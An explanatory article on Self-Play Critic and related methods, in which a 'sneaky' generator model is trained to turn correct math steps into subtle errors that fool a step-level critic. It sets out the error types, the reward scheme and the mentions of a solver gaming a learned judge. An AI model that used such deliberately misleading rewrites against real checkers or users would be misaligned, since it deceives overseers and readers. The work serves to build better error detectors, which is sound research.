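# Sneaky-step generators and step critics in mathematical reasoning self-play

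## Why train a model to judge single steps of a solution?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematical problems in a series of written steps. Each step is a line or short paragraph that builds on the ones before it, and the last step gives the answer. A step-level critic is a second language model that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and judges whether the current step is correct. Training a critic normally requires many steps already marked right or wrong, and marking them is expensive. Since 2025, researchers have tried to avoid this expense with a game in which one model rewrites correct steps so that they are wrong but look right, and another learns by trying to catch them.

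### Checking the answer and checking the step

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives an example of how hard a wrong step can be to spot. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double; if it is even, all the even numbers halve. What is the probability that the second roll is a 2?

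Two of the six faces are odd, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3. The faces are then 2, 2, 6, 4, 6, 8, and a 2 comes up with probability 2/6. The first roll is even with probability 2/3. In that case the faces are 1, 1, 3, 2, 3, 4, and a 2 comes up with probability 1/6. The total probability of a 2 is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues trained a model to corrupt steps like these, and they show its output from three points in training. Early on, it wrote that the die has "three odd numbers 1, 3 and three even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8", an error that can be spotted without looking at the problem. Later, it doubled every face after an odd roll, which is plausible on its own and wrong only because it contradicts the rule in the question. Later still, it found the right probabilities and faces for both cases, then took their plain average: (2/6 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/4. The calculations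 in that step are all correct, but the average treats the two cases as equally likely, just after the model wrote that one is twice as likely as the other.

The crude miscount also leads to 1/4 if the rest of the solution follows from it correctly. Checking the final answer against an answer key therefore marks both solutions wrong without showing where the error is. It also passes any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which is common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to look for errors in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

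A judge trained on steps may not pick better solutions than a judge trained on answers, and the early evidence was mixed. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on grade-school mathematics and found similar error rates in the final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Each judge chose the best of 100 solutions to each question from a set of recent American school and competition exams. The judge trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the judge trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. The two judges had been trained on different sets of solutions, which could explain part of the gap, but feedback on steps also did better in a smaller experiment where only the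 feedback differed. The researchers' explanation is that a judge trained only on final results has to infer where a failed solution went wrong.

### Scores and written critiques

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step only a score, usually the probability that the step is correct. Comparing whole solutions requires combining these scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, so three steps scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 would give a solution score of about 0.28. Other researchers use the lowest score, here 0.30. A PRM is fast because it scores every step in one pass over the solution.

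A critic writes its reasons before its verdict. Given the averaging step in the die problem, it might write that the odd case has probability 1/3 but the step weights it by 1/2, so the step is incorrect. This takes more computation per step, but it lets the model reason before giving a verdict, and a person can read the objection and dispute it. Zheng and colleagues found that the better general-purpose language models, simply prompted to criticise solutions step by step, did better than the openly available PRMs of late 2024, which did poorly on problems harder than those in their training data.

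### Why step labels are scarce

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPC* that step labels are scarce because labelling takes expertise, labels quickly become outdated, and there is no definite answer to check a step against.

Finding errors in solutions by hand requires experts. For ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and asked them to find the earliest error, if any, in each solution. The annotators hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. For each solution, three out of at most five annotators had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the material, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

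The claim about ageing is plausible but harder to confirm. Labels collected on the output of one solver (the model that writes the solutions) cover the mistakes that solver tends to make, and its successors may make others. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that, on MATH, its automatic labels trained a better PRM for open models than human labels on a GPT-4 model's output did. The paper attributed this partly to the mismatch between solvers, but its dataset was also four times larger, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. A year later, Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on those same human labels, and it beat the other open PRMs on solutions by Qwen and Llama models, so the labels were still useful then.

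The lack of an answer key is probably the hardest of these difficulties, because more money would not solve it. A problem can have many correct solutions, so a step that differs from the textbook's may still be right. After a first mistake, it also becomes unclear what "correct" means. If a solver finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does faultless algebra with the 2, the later steps could be called right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this question by asking only for the earliest error.

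### Where labels have come from

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label the steps of solutions written by a single model, which they had fine-tuned from GPT-4. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but made no progress or were subtly misleading. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

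For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labellers mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the best process reward model (PRM) so far had scored highly, because obvious errors teach a judge little. In a small-scale simulation, this selection improved the data efficiency of labelling by an estimated factor of about 2.6. The finding matters for later work on sneaky-step generators, because a model that deliberately writes convincing errors could supply such examples.

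Wang and colleagues replaced human labeling with an automatic method. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a model continues the solution from that step to a final answer several times, and a program checks each answer against the key. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one of these completions is correct and 0 otherwise, while the "soft" label is the fraction that are correct. If three of eight completions are correct, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8. On 160 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, hard labels from four completions matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Using more completions made the hard labels less accurate, probably because a bad step is labeled good if even one completion reaches the correct answer by luck.

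This method measures whether a solver can still reach the correct answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is true. A capable solver given the false claim about "three odd numbers 1, 3" may correct the count without saying so and reach the right answer, 2/9, so the false step gets a good label.

Formal tools offer stricter labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes step labels from Z3, a program that tests whether a logical statement follows from others, but somebody must first put each step into a form that Z3 can process. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still lists the need for step-level supervision among the drawbacks of process reward models (PRMs), along with the risk that a solver learns to game a learned judge. Deliberately planting errors also produces labels, since whoever plants an error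 knows where it is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that CriticGPT, a code critic trained with inserted bugs, caught many more such bugs than human contractors did.

### The test sets

Researchers use PRM800K for testing as well as training. Chen and colleagues took 1,341 pairs of steps from its test portion. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial solution.

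ProcessBench takes its problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and its solutions from twelve different models. Chen and colleagues took 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from it. They say they took one correct step from each correct solution, but the annotators found only 1,179 solutions without errors. Some of the correct steps must therefore come from solutions that contain a mistake, or several must come from the same solution.

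*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which covers the much longer solutions of newer "reasoning" models, which try an approach, re-examine it and start again. It has 1,236 solutions, 562 of them mathematical, averaging about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Human annotators marked each section for errors and for whether it helped reach the answer. Chen and colleagues used 1,542 steps from the mathematical part, half of them wrong.

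MATH500 and AIME 2024 have final answers but no step labels, so they can show whether a critic helps a solver, but not whether its individual verdicts are right. MATH500 consists of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues picked at random from the MATH test set and held back when they moved the other 4,500 into their training data. AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of that year, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

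On both sets, a critic competes with self-consistency, a method that needs no judge. The solver writes several solutions to the same problem, and the method returns the most common final answer. If five attempts at the die problem gave 2/9, 1/4, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/6, it would return 2/9. The method fails when most attempts share the same mistake.

### The training methods and the game

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, making those outputs more probable. It works well for teaching a role or a format, but the model learns only from examples that somebody has prepared.

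In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Pushed too far, this can leave a model writing strange text that happens to score well. Researchers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise the average of

R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R is the reward, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, and β a number that sets the price of drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs of the model in training. It is zero while the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part.

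Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is another copy of the learner, or a model that learns alongside it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, became stronger than any human at Go through self-play, without studying human games. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves too, which keeps the practice difficult. The rules of Go determine who has won, but with mathematical steps a person or program must first establish that the rewritten step really is wrong, and much depends on how well that check works.

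In the self-play game, a sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution so that it is wrong but looks right. A critic judges the step, given the problem and the steps before it. The critic gets a reward for a correct verdict, the generator gets one for a wrong step that the critic accepts, and both train on the results.

Chen and colleagues published this design in April 2025 as Self-Play Critic (SPC), with a critic that writes out its reasons. In November 2025, Juneja and colleagues published Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models (APRM), which replaces the critic with a process reward model (PRM).

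## How are the misleading steps made, and how is it known that they are wrong?

SPC's sneaky generator starts from mistakes that people have already found. Chen and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect next steps from PRM800K, like the pairs in their test set, and used them to teach a model to turn a correct step into an incorrect one.

### Teaching a model to write errors

Each pair contains a correct step and an incorrect one but no explanation of how to turn the first into the second, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write one. They prompted it to act as a mathematics teacher and convert the last step of a partial solution into an incorrect one, "subtle enough to be easily overlooked". GPT-4 had to explain what the correct step does, choose one of five error types, describe the change in detail and finish with the incorrect step. They also gave it the incorrect step from PRM800K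 and told it to arrive at that step without revealing that it knew it in advance. The errors in the resulting data are therefore ones that a model made while trying to solve the problem and a person caught, and GPT-4 invented only the explanation of how to produce them.

The prompt lists typical cases under each error type. The table gives one case per type, with an illustration that is not from the paper.

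| Error type | A case from the prompt | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | systematic counting error | counting the whole numbers from 5 to 12 as 12 − 5 = 7, when there are 8 |
| Calculation error | incorrect factorisation | writing x² − 9 as (x − 3)² |
| Misunderstanding the conditions | use of an incomplete condition | listing the positive solutions when the problem asks for positive even ones |
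| Incorrect rules, formulas or properties | incorrect identification of prime numbers | treating 91 as prime, when it is 7 × 13 |
| Incorrect approach | incomplete solution | solving x² = 9 by giving x = 3 and stopping |

The types overlap, and they probably matter mostly because they make the errors more varied. The last one is a little odd because an incomplete solution may contain nothing false. For example, it is true that 3 is a solution of x² = 9, but this leaves out −3.

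Chen and colleagues collected 13,000 of these conversions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. This is an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, and the critic starts from it too. The input x consists of the problem, the earlier steps and the correct step. The target output y is GPT-4's conversion, which ends with the incorrect step. Training lowers the average of

−log π(y | x),

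where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole target text. The quantity is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Training made three passes over the data, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The prompt at this stage leaves out the incorrect step from PRM800K, so the model has to learn to invent an error for itself.

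Chen and colleagues show one result. The problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Each base-4 digit corresponds to two binary digits, so the solver splits the number into pairs from the right, 1 | 01 | 10 | 01, and gets the digits 1, 1, 2 and 1. The original step combines them into 1121, which is 89 in ordinary notation. The generator first writes that it will make a calculation error when it joins the digits. It then keeps the wording of the step almost unchanged and gives the result as 11121, which is 345. (The critic caught this one.)

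The paper's abstract describes the game as "eliminating the need for manual step-level annotation", which is true only of the rounds of play. The generator learned to write errors from pairs that people had labelled, and the critic's first training also relied on PRM800K's labels. The method offers a way to keep producing labelled steps after the human labels run out.

### Choosing the problems and the steps

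For the game, Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt problems from the PRM800K training set. Using several solvers exposes the critic to more than one style of solution.

Each solver first tries each problem four times. If all four attempts fail, the problem is dropped for that solver. A problem counts as medium if one or two attempts succeed and easy if three or four do. Medium problems supply about 90% of the training data and easy ones about 10%, on the grounds that the models have little left to learn from easy problems. The solver then writes 16 solutions to each medium problem but reuses its first four for each easy one. The generator then rewrites one randomly chosen step in each solution that reaches the right answer.

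Four attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. If a solver gets a problem right 10% of the time, it will fail all four attempts with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so about two thirds of such problems drop out. This removes many of the hardest problems that the solver can do at all, though a problem that drops out for the smallest solver may stay in for the largest. A problem that the solver gets right 75% of the time will land in the medium group about 26% of the time, but this only makes the mix of difficulties less exact.

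The steps labeled "correct" come from solutions with the right final answer, and no person checks them. The ProcessBench annotations showed that such solutions can still contain wrong steps. Most of their steps are presumably sound, but some wrong ones probably reach the critic labeled "correct".

### The completion check

The generator often fails to produce a usable error. It may reword the correct step or introduce a slip that doesn't affect the rest of the solution. Just after fine-tuning, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, only 21.5% of its rewrites passed the check SPC uses to sort them.

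To check a pair of steps, the solver that wrote the solution continues it N times from the original step and N times from the rewritten step, each time to a final answer. A program compares these answers with the answer key. If at least 75% of the completions from the original step are right and none of those from the rewritten step are, the pair is accepted, and the original counts as correct and the rewrite as incorrect. In the base-4 example, the solution is almost finished, so the solver would normally copy the number in the step, 1121 or 11121, into its final answer. Completions from the original step would then be right nearly every time, and those from the rewrite would never be right.

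Comparing two versions of the same step is the best feature of this design. If completions from a single step rarely succeed, the step could be wrong or the problem could just be hard. In SPC, both sets of completions share the problem and all the earlier steps, so a drop in success rate from 75% to 0% must come from the rewritten step or from chance.

The comparison also avoids the difficulty of locating an error, because SPC inserts the error at a known step. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four open models continue the solutions in ProcessBench eight times from each step. They took the first step from which no continuation succeeded as the model's estimate of the error's location, then compared it with the human labels. The estimates were usually close but tended to be too late, because a model could often recover from the real error and failed only after further errors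 had accumulated.

Requiring a 75% success rate from the original step makes sense for a related reason: a solver that cannot finish a problem will fail even from correct steps, so its failures are little evidence about the step. Ding and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each problem from 16 attempts, and found that models labelled correct steps as wrong mostly on problems they seldom solved. The labels were most accurate on problems with high success rates, which they defined as 75% and above. Their figure is for whole problems and SPC's is for completions from partway through a solution, but the same reasoning applies.

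The requirement is hard to meet on the problems chosen. On a medium problem, the solver succeeds in one or two of four attempts from the beginning, yet it must succeed in at least three of four from the original step. It will usually do so only when the hard part is already done. The accepted errors therefore probably come late in their solutions more often than randomly chosen steps would. Chen and colleagues do not report where the errors occur.

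### How many completions?

Chen and colleagues write that the completions are "repeated N times" but don't give N in either the first version of the paper or the conference version. The README they published with their code covers the critic's data, training and evaluation but doesn't mention the check. Related work commonly uses eight completions, and a 75% threshold is easy to apply to four, eight or sixteen, but neither fact establishes what N was.

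The number of completions matters because the check requires every completion to fail, and a few can easily all fail by chance. If the solver has probability p of reaching the right answer from the rewritten step, N independent completions all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

| True chance of success from the rewritten step | No success in 4 | No success in 8 | No success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
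| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A step that still leads to the right answer a quarter of the time would thus show a 0% success rate in 32% of checks with four completions, but in only 1% of checks with sixteen. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a success rate from a few completions is noisy and could change if the procedure were repeated. The paper therefore treats the label as K successes out of N tries, which preserves the difference between a small sample and a large one. SPC's rule discards that difference because it counts both no successes in four and no successes in sixteen as 0%. At the usual 95% level, the first result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 53%, and the second only with rates up to 17%.

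How much harm this does depends on what kind of rewrite gets through. If the generator changes nothing of substance, the original and the rewrite have the same chance of success, and the pair passes only if the original does well and the rewrite does badly by chance. With four completions and a true chance of 40%, the original reaches 75% with probability 18% and the rewrite fails every time with probability 13%, so the pair passes about 2% of the time. This is close to the highest pass rate for any chance of success, so even a small N filters out most harmless paraphrases.

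The check gives much less protection against a rewrite that is true but useless. Suppose the original step contains the idea needed to solve a medium problem, and the rewrite replaces it with a correct remark that doesn't help. The solver is then roughly back where it began, which may mean a 25% chance of success. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time from the original step, such a pair passes about 30% of checks with four completions, 10% with eight and 1% with sixteen. Each pass would produce a wrong label, and how common these are depends on the number of completions, which the paper doesn't report.

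### Where failing and being wrong come apart

More completions would reduce the noise, but the check would still not establish whether a step is true, because a solver can correct a false step, as in the die problem, or fail after a true one.

If the solver corrects the extra digit in 11121 and answers 1121 in even one of eight completions, SPC discards the pair and counts the rewrite as a failure for the generator in training. The game therefore favours errors that the solver doesn't correct, which may be reasonable, since those are the errors for which a solver needs a critic. But SPC also discards errors that don't affect the answer, such as a false aside that no later step uses, even though human labellers would mark them as errors.

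The damage to the critic is smaller than in ordinary labelling from completions. Math-Shepherd's method labels a repaired error "correct", so a judge trained on such labels learns to accept such errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. On the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 1.2% of the errors, while a PRM built from the same model and trained on PRM800K's human labels located 28.2%. SPC leaves out the rewrites that fail its check instead of labelling them correct, so its critic should learn less of this tolerance, though it can still learn some from faulty original steps.

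A step can also be correct but unhelpful. To find the sum 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100), a good solution writes each term 1/(n(n+1)) as 1/n − 1/(n+1), so that nearly everything cancels, leaving 99/100. Suppose the rewritten step instead puts all the terms over the common denominator 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100). This is valid, but a small model that continues from it will probably fail to get through the arithmetic. If all its completions fail, the critic will be trained to call a valid step incorrect.

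PRM800K's labellers could mark a valid but useless step as neutral, but SPC's check has no equivalent, and "incomplete solution", one of the cases in the generator's prompt, is close to a request for such steps. The fine-tuning discourages them, since all its examples end in steps that people had marked as wrong. But once play begins, the generator is rewarded for a step that makes the solver fail and that the critic accepts, and a good critic should accept a valid, useless step. To test whether the generator drifts toward such steps, a mathematician could read a few hundred accepted steps and count the ones that contain no error, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a count.

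The verdict also varies with the solver. A strong solver recovers from more errors, and a weak one fails more often even after correct steps, so the same rewrite may count as wrong for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and be discarded for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a step is correct should not depend on who continues from it. On part of PRM800K's test set, the paper found that hard labels from completions matched human labels between 61.0% and 66.5% of the time across seven solvers. Two of the seven are also solvers in SPC, and they came near the bottom, with 61.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 63.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

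The 61% figure is far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues reported for Math-Shepherd on 160 steps, which suggests that a small check on one set of solutions is a poor guide to the quality of such labels elsewhere. But 61% does not measure the accuracy of SPC's labels. Xie and colleagues labelled every step a solver wrote, including the doubtful ones in the middle, while SPC keeps only the pairs at the two extremes and deliberately plants an error in one half of each pair.

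As a partial remedy, Xie and colleagues had a second model check whether each completion that reached the right answer openly corrected the step in question later on. Completions that did so no longer counted as successes. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2% when a model of the same size did the checking, and to 71.0% when a 14-billion-parameter model did. Repairs thus explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remains. The same filter would suit SPC, which currently discards a pair when a completion begins by correcting the rewritten step, even though that correction is good evidence that the step is wrong.

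### Completions or a model judge?

Chen and colleagues briefly reject the simpler method of asking a strong language model whether a rewritten step is wrong, because they say model judges "inevitably introduce bias". They also say that having people check the steps would take too much labour.

The best evidence on this choice points the other way, at least for ordinary step labels. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways, once from completions and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels, and a third on the human labels of PRM800K. They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first error in each solution or confirm that there was none. The scores below are the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the PRM found the right step and the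 percentage of error-free solutions that it passed, so a score is low if either percentage is low.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

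Completions gave the best labels for grade-school problems and by far the worst for Olympiad problems. The PRM trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions in OlympiadBench, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. This would be expected if solvers often fail after correct steps on hard problems. The first two rows differ only in the source of the labels, but the comparison with human labels is less controlled because PRM800K also contains different solutions.

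The ranking changed when the three PRMs were tested on choosing the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer. The PRM trained on completions came first, averaging 65.9% over seven test sets, against 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. These differences are small, and a plain majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2%. Still, the ranking fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that completions measure a solver's chance of reaching the right answer more than the correctness of a step.

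Two of their other results bear on SPC's design. They varied the cut-off for calling a step wrong from zero successes in eight completions to seven, and performance fell as the cut-off rose. This supports SPC's requirement of zero successes. They also kept only the solutions where the completions and the model judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40%. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the labels from completions.

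None of this shows that SPC would do better with a judge. Zhang and colleagues labelled solutions without filtering them, many on problems where the solver was weak, and SPC's 75% condition removes much of that trouble. A stronger argument against a judge than the one in the paper is that the generator trains against whatever decides that a step is wrong. If a language model decides, the generator will earn rewards for correct steps that the judge mistakenly rejects, and the critic will then learn the judge's mistakes. An answer key cannot be exploited in this way, but it leaves a similar loophole for steps that are true but useless. A judge is well placed to close that loophole, because it can check whether anything in the step is false. The natural design would count a step as wrong only if no completion from it succeeds and a judge can name the error. Chen and colleagues do not report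 trying it.

### The need for known answers

The check compares final answers with an answer key, so SPC can train only on problems with known answers. This requirement is much easier to meet than a need for labelled steps, since large collections of problems with answers exist. Zhang and colleagues began with about 500,000 such problems.

Checking completions against an answer key rules out proofs, which have no short final answer to compare, and open problems, which have no key. It also works poorly for questions with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a misled solver that guesses will be right half the time, so eight completions would all fail only 0.4% of the time, and hardly any planted error would pass the check. The answers to MATH problems are mostly numbers or expressions that a misled solver is unlikely to guess.

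In APRM, Juneja and colleagues use fixed rules to compare the rewritten step with a reference solution instead of using completions, so they need a worked solution to each problem as well as its answer.

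## Who is rewarded for what, and how are the two models trained?

Like the generator, SPC's critic has to learn its role from examples before self-play begins. Chen and colleagues wanted a critic that gives reasons for its verdicts, but PRM800K labels each step without explaining the labels, so they needed written critiques.

### Preparing the critic

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write the critiques. This model has about seven billion parameters and was trained to imitate R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. On ProcessBench, reasoning models had been better critics than ordinary chat models. The researchers gave the model steps from PRM800K, half of which human annotators had labeled correct and half incorrect, along with the problem and the earlier steps. They asked it for a summary of the reasoning so far, a critique of the last step and a one-word verdict.

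The raw critiques were long and full of second-guessing, and many didn't follow the requested format, so their verdicts were hard to extract. GPT-4o therefore rewrote each one in a short standard form. (The body of the paper names GPT-4, but the appendix identifies the version as GPT-4o.) Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o that the draft was accurate but wordy, so its job was mainly to edit. They also told it to put the analysis before the conclusion, which makes sense because a language model can't base a conclusion on analysis it hasn't written yet. Finally, they told it not to count an incomplete solution as an error, since the critic usually sees a solution that is still in progress.

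The resulting critique of the base-4 step describes how the step combines the digits found earlier, corrects 11121 to 1121, and labels the step incorrect.

Chen and colleagues then dropped every critique whose verdict disagreed with the human label in PRM800K. This left about 21,800 critiques, 9,400 of correct steps and 12,400 of incorrect ones. Since they had started with equal numbers of each, the model that wrote the critiques was presumably right more often about incorrect steps. On the PRM800K test pairs, it also did better on incorrect steps, rejecting 75.5% of them and accepting 67.3% of the correct ones.

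This filter checks only a critique's verdict, not its reasoning. A critic that guesses will match the label half the time, and a critic may also reject a wrong step by citing an error that isn't there. So some of the 21,800 critiques probably reach the right verdict through a bad argument. The game does not correct this directly, because its rewards also depend only on the verdict.

Every example in the preparation thus relies on a human label, and only the rounds of play need no new ones. The preparation also supplies most of the critic's training data. Chen and colleagues report in their conference slides that play produced 13,200 critiques in total.

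### The rewards

Once both models can perform their roles, the generator rewrites steps and the completion check determines which rewrites are valid sneaky steps. The critic then judges these, mixed with correct steps from the solvers' own solutions. The rewards are as follows.

| Step | Outcome | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that fails the completion check | the critic never sees it | −1 | none |
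| Valid sneaky step | the critic rejects it | −1 | +1 |
| Valid sneaky step | the critic accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Correct step | the critic accepts it | none | +1 |
| Correct step | the critic rejects it | none | −1 |

In the base-4 example, the critic earned +1 and the generator −1. The generator would also have received −1 if it had only reworded the correct step. A generator that always writes real but obvious errors therefore earns no more than one that copies its input. (In APRM, Juneja and colleagues give 0 for an error that is caught and −1 for a rewrite that isn't wrong.)

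The two rewards add up to zero only on valid sneaky steps. In Adversarial Taboo, one of the games that inspired SPC, one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used this game to train language models. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unawares, while the defender tries to guess it. A program can settle the result by searching the conversation for the word. In SPC, the generator can lose before the critic judges anything, because it must first produce a real error. The critic must also judge steps that the generator did not alter.

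The correct steps are there because without them the critic could win every time by answering "incorrect". To see how much they matter, let c be the share of correct steps among those the critic judges. Its average reward is then

2 × [c × recall on correct steps + (1 − c) × recall on erroneous steps] − 1.

A critic that rejects everything earns the maximum reward, +1, if c is 0, but averages 0 if c is one half, the same as a critic that guesses. With an equal mix, the average reward is twice the accuracy that SPC reports, minus 1.

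These models can reject steps indiscriminately. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the critic's starting model, to act as a critic on the PRM800K test pairs, it rejected 81.6% of the incorrect steps but accepted only 24.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, its average reward would be 0.63 in a game with only incorrect steps and 0.06 in a game with an equal mix. A critic that judged 75% of each kind correctly would average 0.50 in either game. In a game without correct steps, the untrained model would therefore score higher than a much better critic.

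Chen and colleagues say that half of the critic's training samples from self-play are correct critiques and half are incorrect. They do not report what share of the critiqued steps were correct, although the mix of correct and incorrect steps discourages a critic from rejecting every step. Anyone could calculate that share from the training data they released with their code.

### How often does the generator win?

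The generator earns +1 only if its rewrite passes the completion check and the critic then accepts it. Let a be the attack success rate and w the win rate, which counts only valid sneaky steps. A rewrite succeeds at both with probability a × w and earns −1 otherwise, so the expected reward is

a × w × (+1) + (1 − a × w) × (−1) = 2 × a × w − 1.

For Sneaky-0, a is 21.5% and w against Critic-0 is 20.6%. Only 4.4% of its rewrites do both, so its expected reward is 2 × 0.215 × 0.206 − 1, or about −0.91. The conference version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives the rates for all three generators, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

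| Generator | Attack success rate | Win rate against Critic-0 | Win rate against Critic-1 | Rewrites that are valid and fool Critic-0 | Expected reward against Critic-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky-0 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% | 4.4% | −0.91 |
| Sneaky-1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 8.3% | −0.83 |
| Sneaky-2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 10.2% | −0.80 |

The share of rewrites that succeed at both more than doubled over two rounds, but about nine in ten of Sneaky-2's rewrites still fail, and two thirds never reach the critic. A generator breaks even when a × w is one half, so even if all of its rewrites were valid, the critic would have to accept half of them.

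Progress was also uneven. In the first round, the win rate against Critic-0 rose by about 12 points, while attack success rose by only 4. In the second, attack success rose by 8 points and the win rate fell by 2. Chen and colleagues do not report how many steps these rates are based on, so the drop may be noise. The second round made the generator better at producing steps that pass the check, but there is no sign that those steps became harder for Critic-0 to catch.

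Against Critic-1, Sneaky-2 would have an expected reward of about −0.90, almost the same as Sneaky-0's against Critic-0. One round of critic training therefore offset two rounds of generator training.

Part of the rise in attack success could also come from true but useless steps, since the completion check can accept those too.

### Training on a fixed set of games

Collecting wins takes a lot of computation. At Sneaky-0's rates, it would take about 45,000 rewrites to find 2,000 that pass the check and fool the critic, and the solver has to complete the solution many times to check each rewrite. This is a good reason to train offline, which means collecting the results of many games and then training on that fixed set. Online training would generate new games after each small change to the model.

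Both models train on the same kind of objective. Write x for the input and y for the whole output, which is a critique for the critic and a conversion ending in a rewritten step for the generator. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of

[π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] · A · ∇ log π(y | x),

where

A = R − b − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the output y more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better the output did than usual. If A is positive, the update moves the parameters in that direction and y becomes more probable, and if A is negative, it moves them the other way.

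The ratio π / π_old corrects for the data having been produced by an earlier version of the model. Here π_old is the model that produced the output and π is the model in training. If training has doubled the probability of a critique, that critique gets twice the weight, because the current model would write it twice as often as it occurs in the data.

This correction can become unstable with long outputs. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that the ratio for a whole output can grow or shrink exponentially with its length, so most practical systems use a separate ratio for each token. SPC's formula uses the ratio for the whole output. If a critique has 200 tokens and training has made each one 1% more likely, that ratio is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. If each token has become 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.13.

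*Leftover Lunch* (2023) uses the same form of objective, treating a complete output as a single action with a single reward. This suits SPC, where a critique earns one reward for one verdict, but it also gives every word in the critique the same credit. If the critic finds the real error but then gives the wrong verdict, training makes both the good analysis and the verdict less probable. Training also reinforces a bad argument when it leads to the right verdict.

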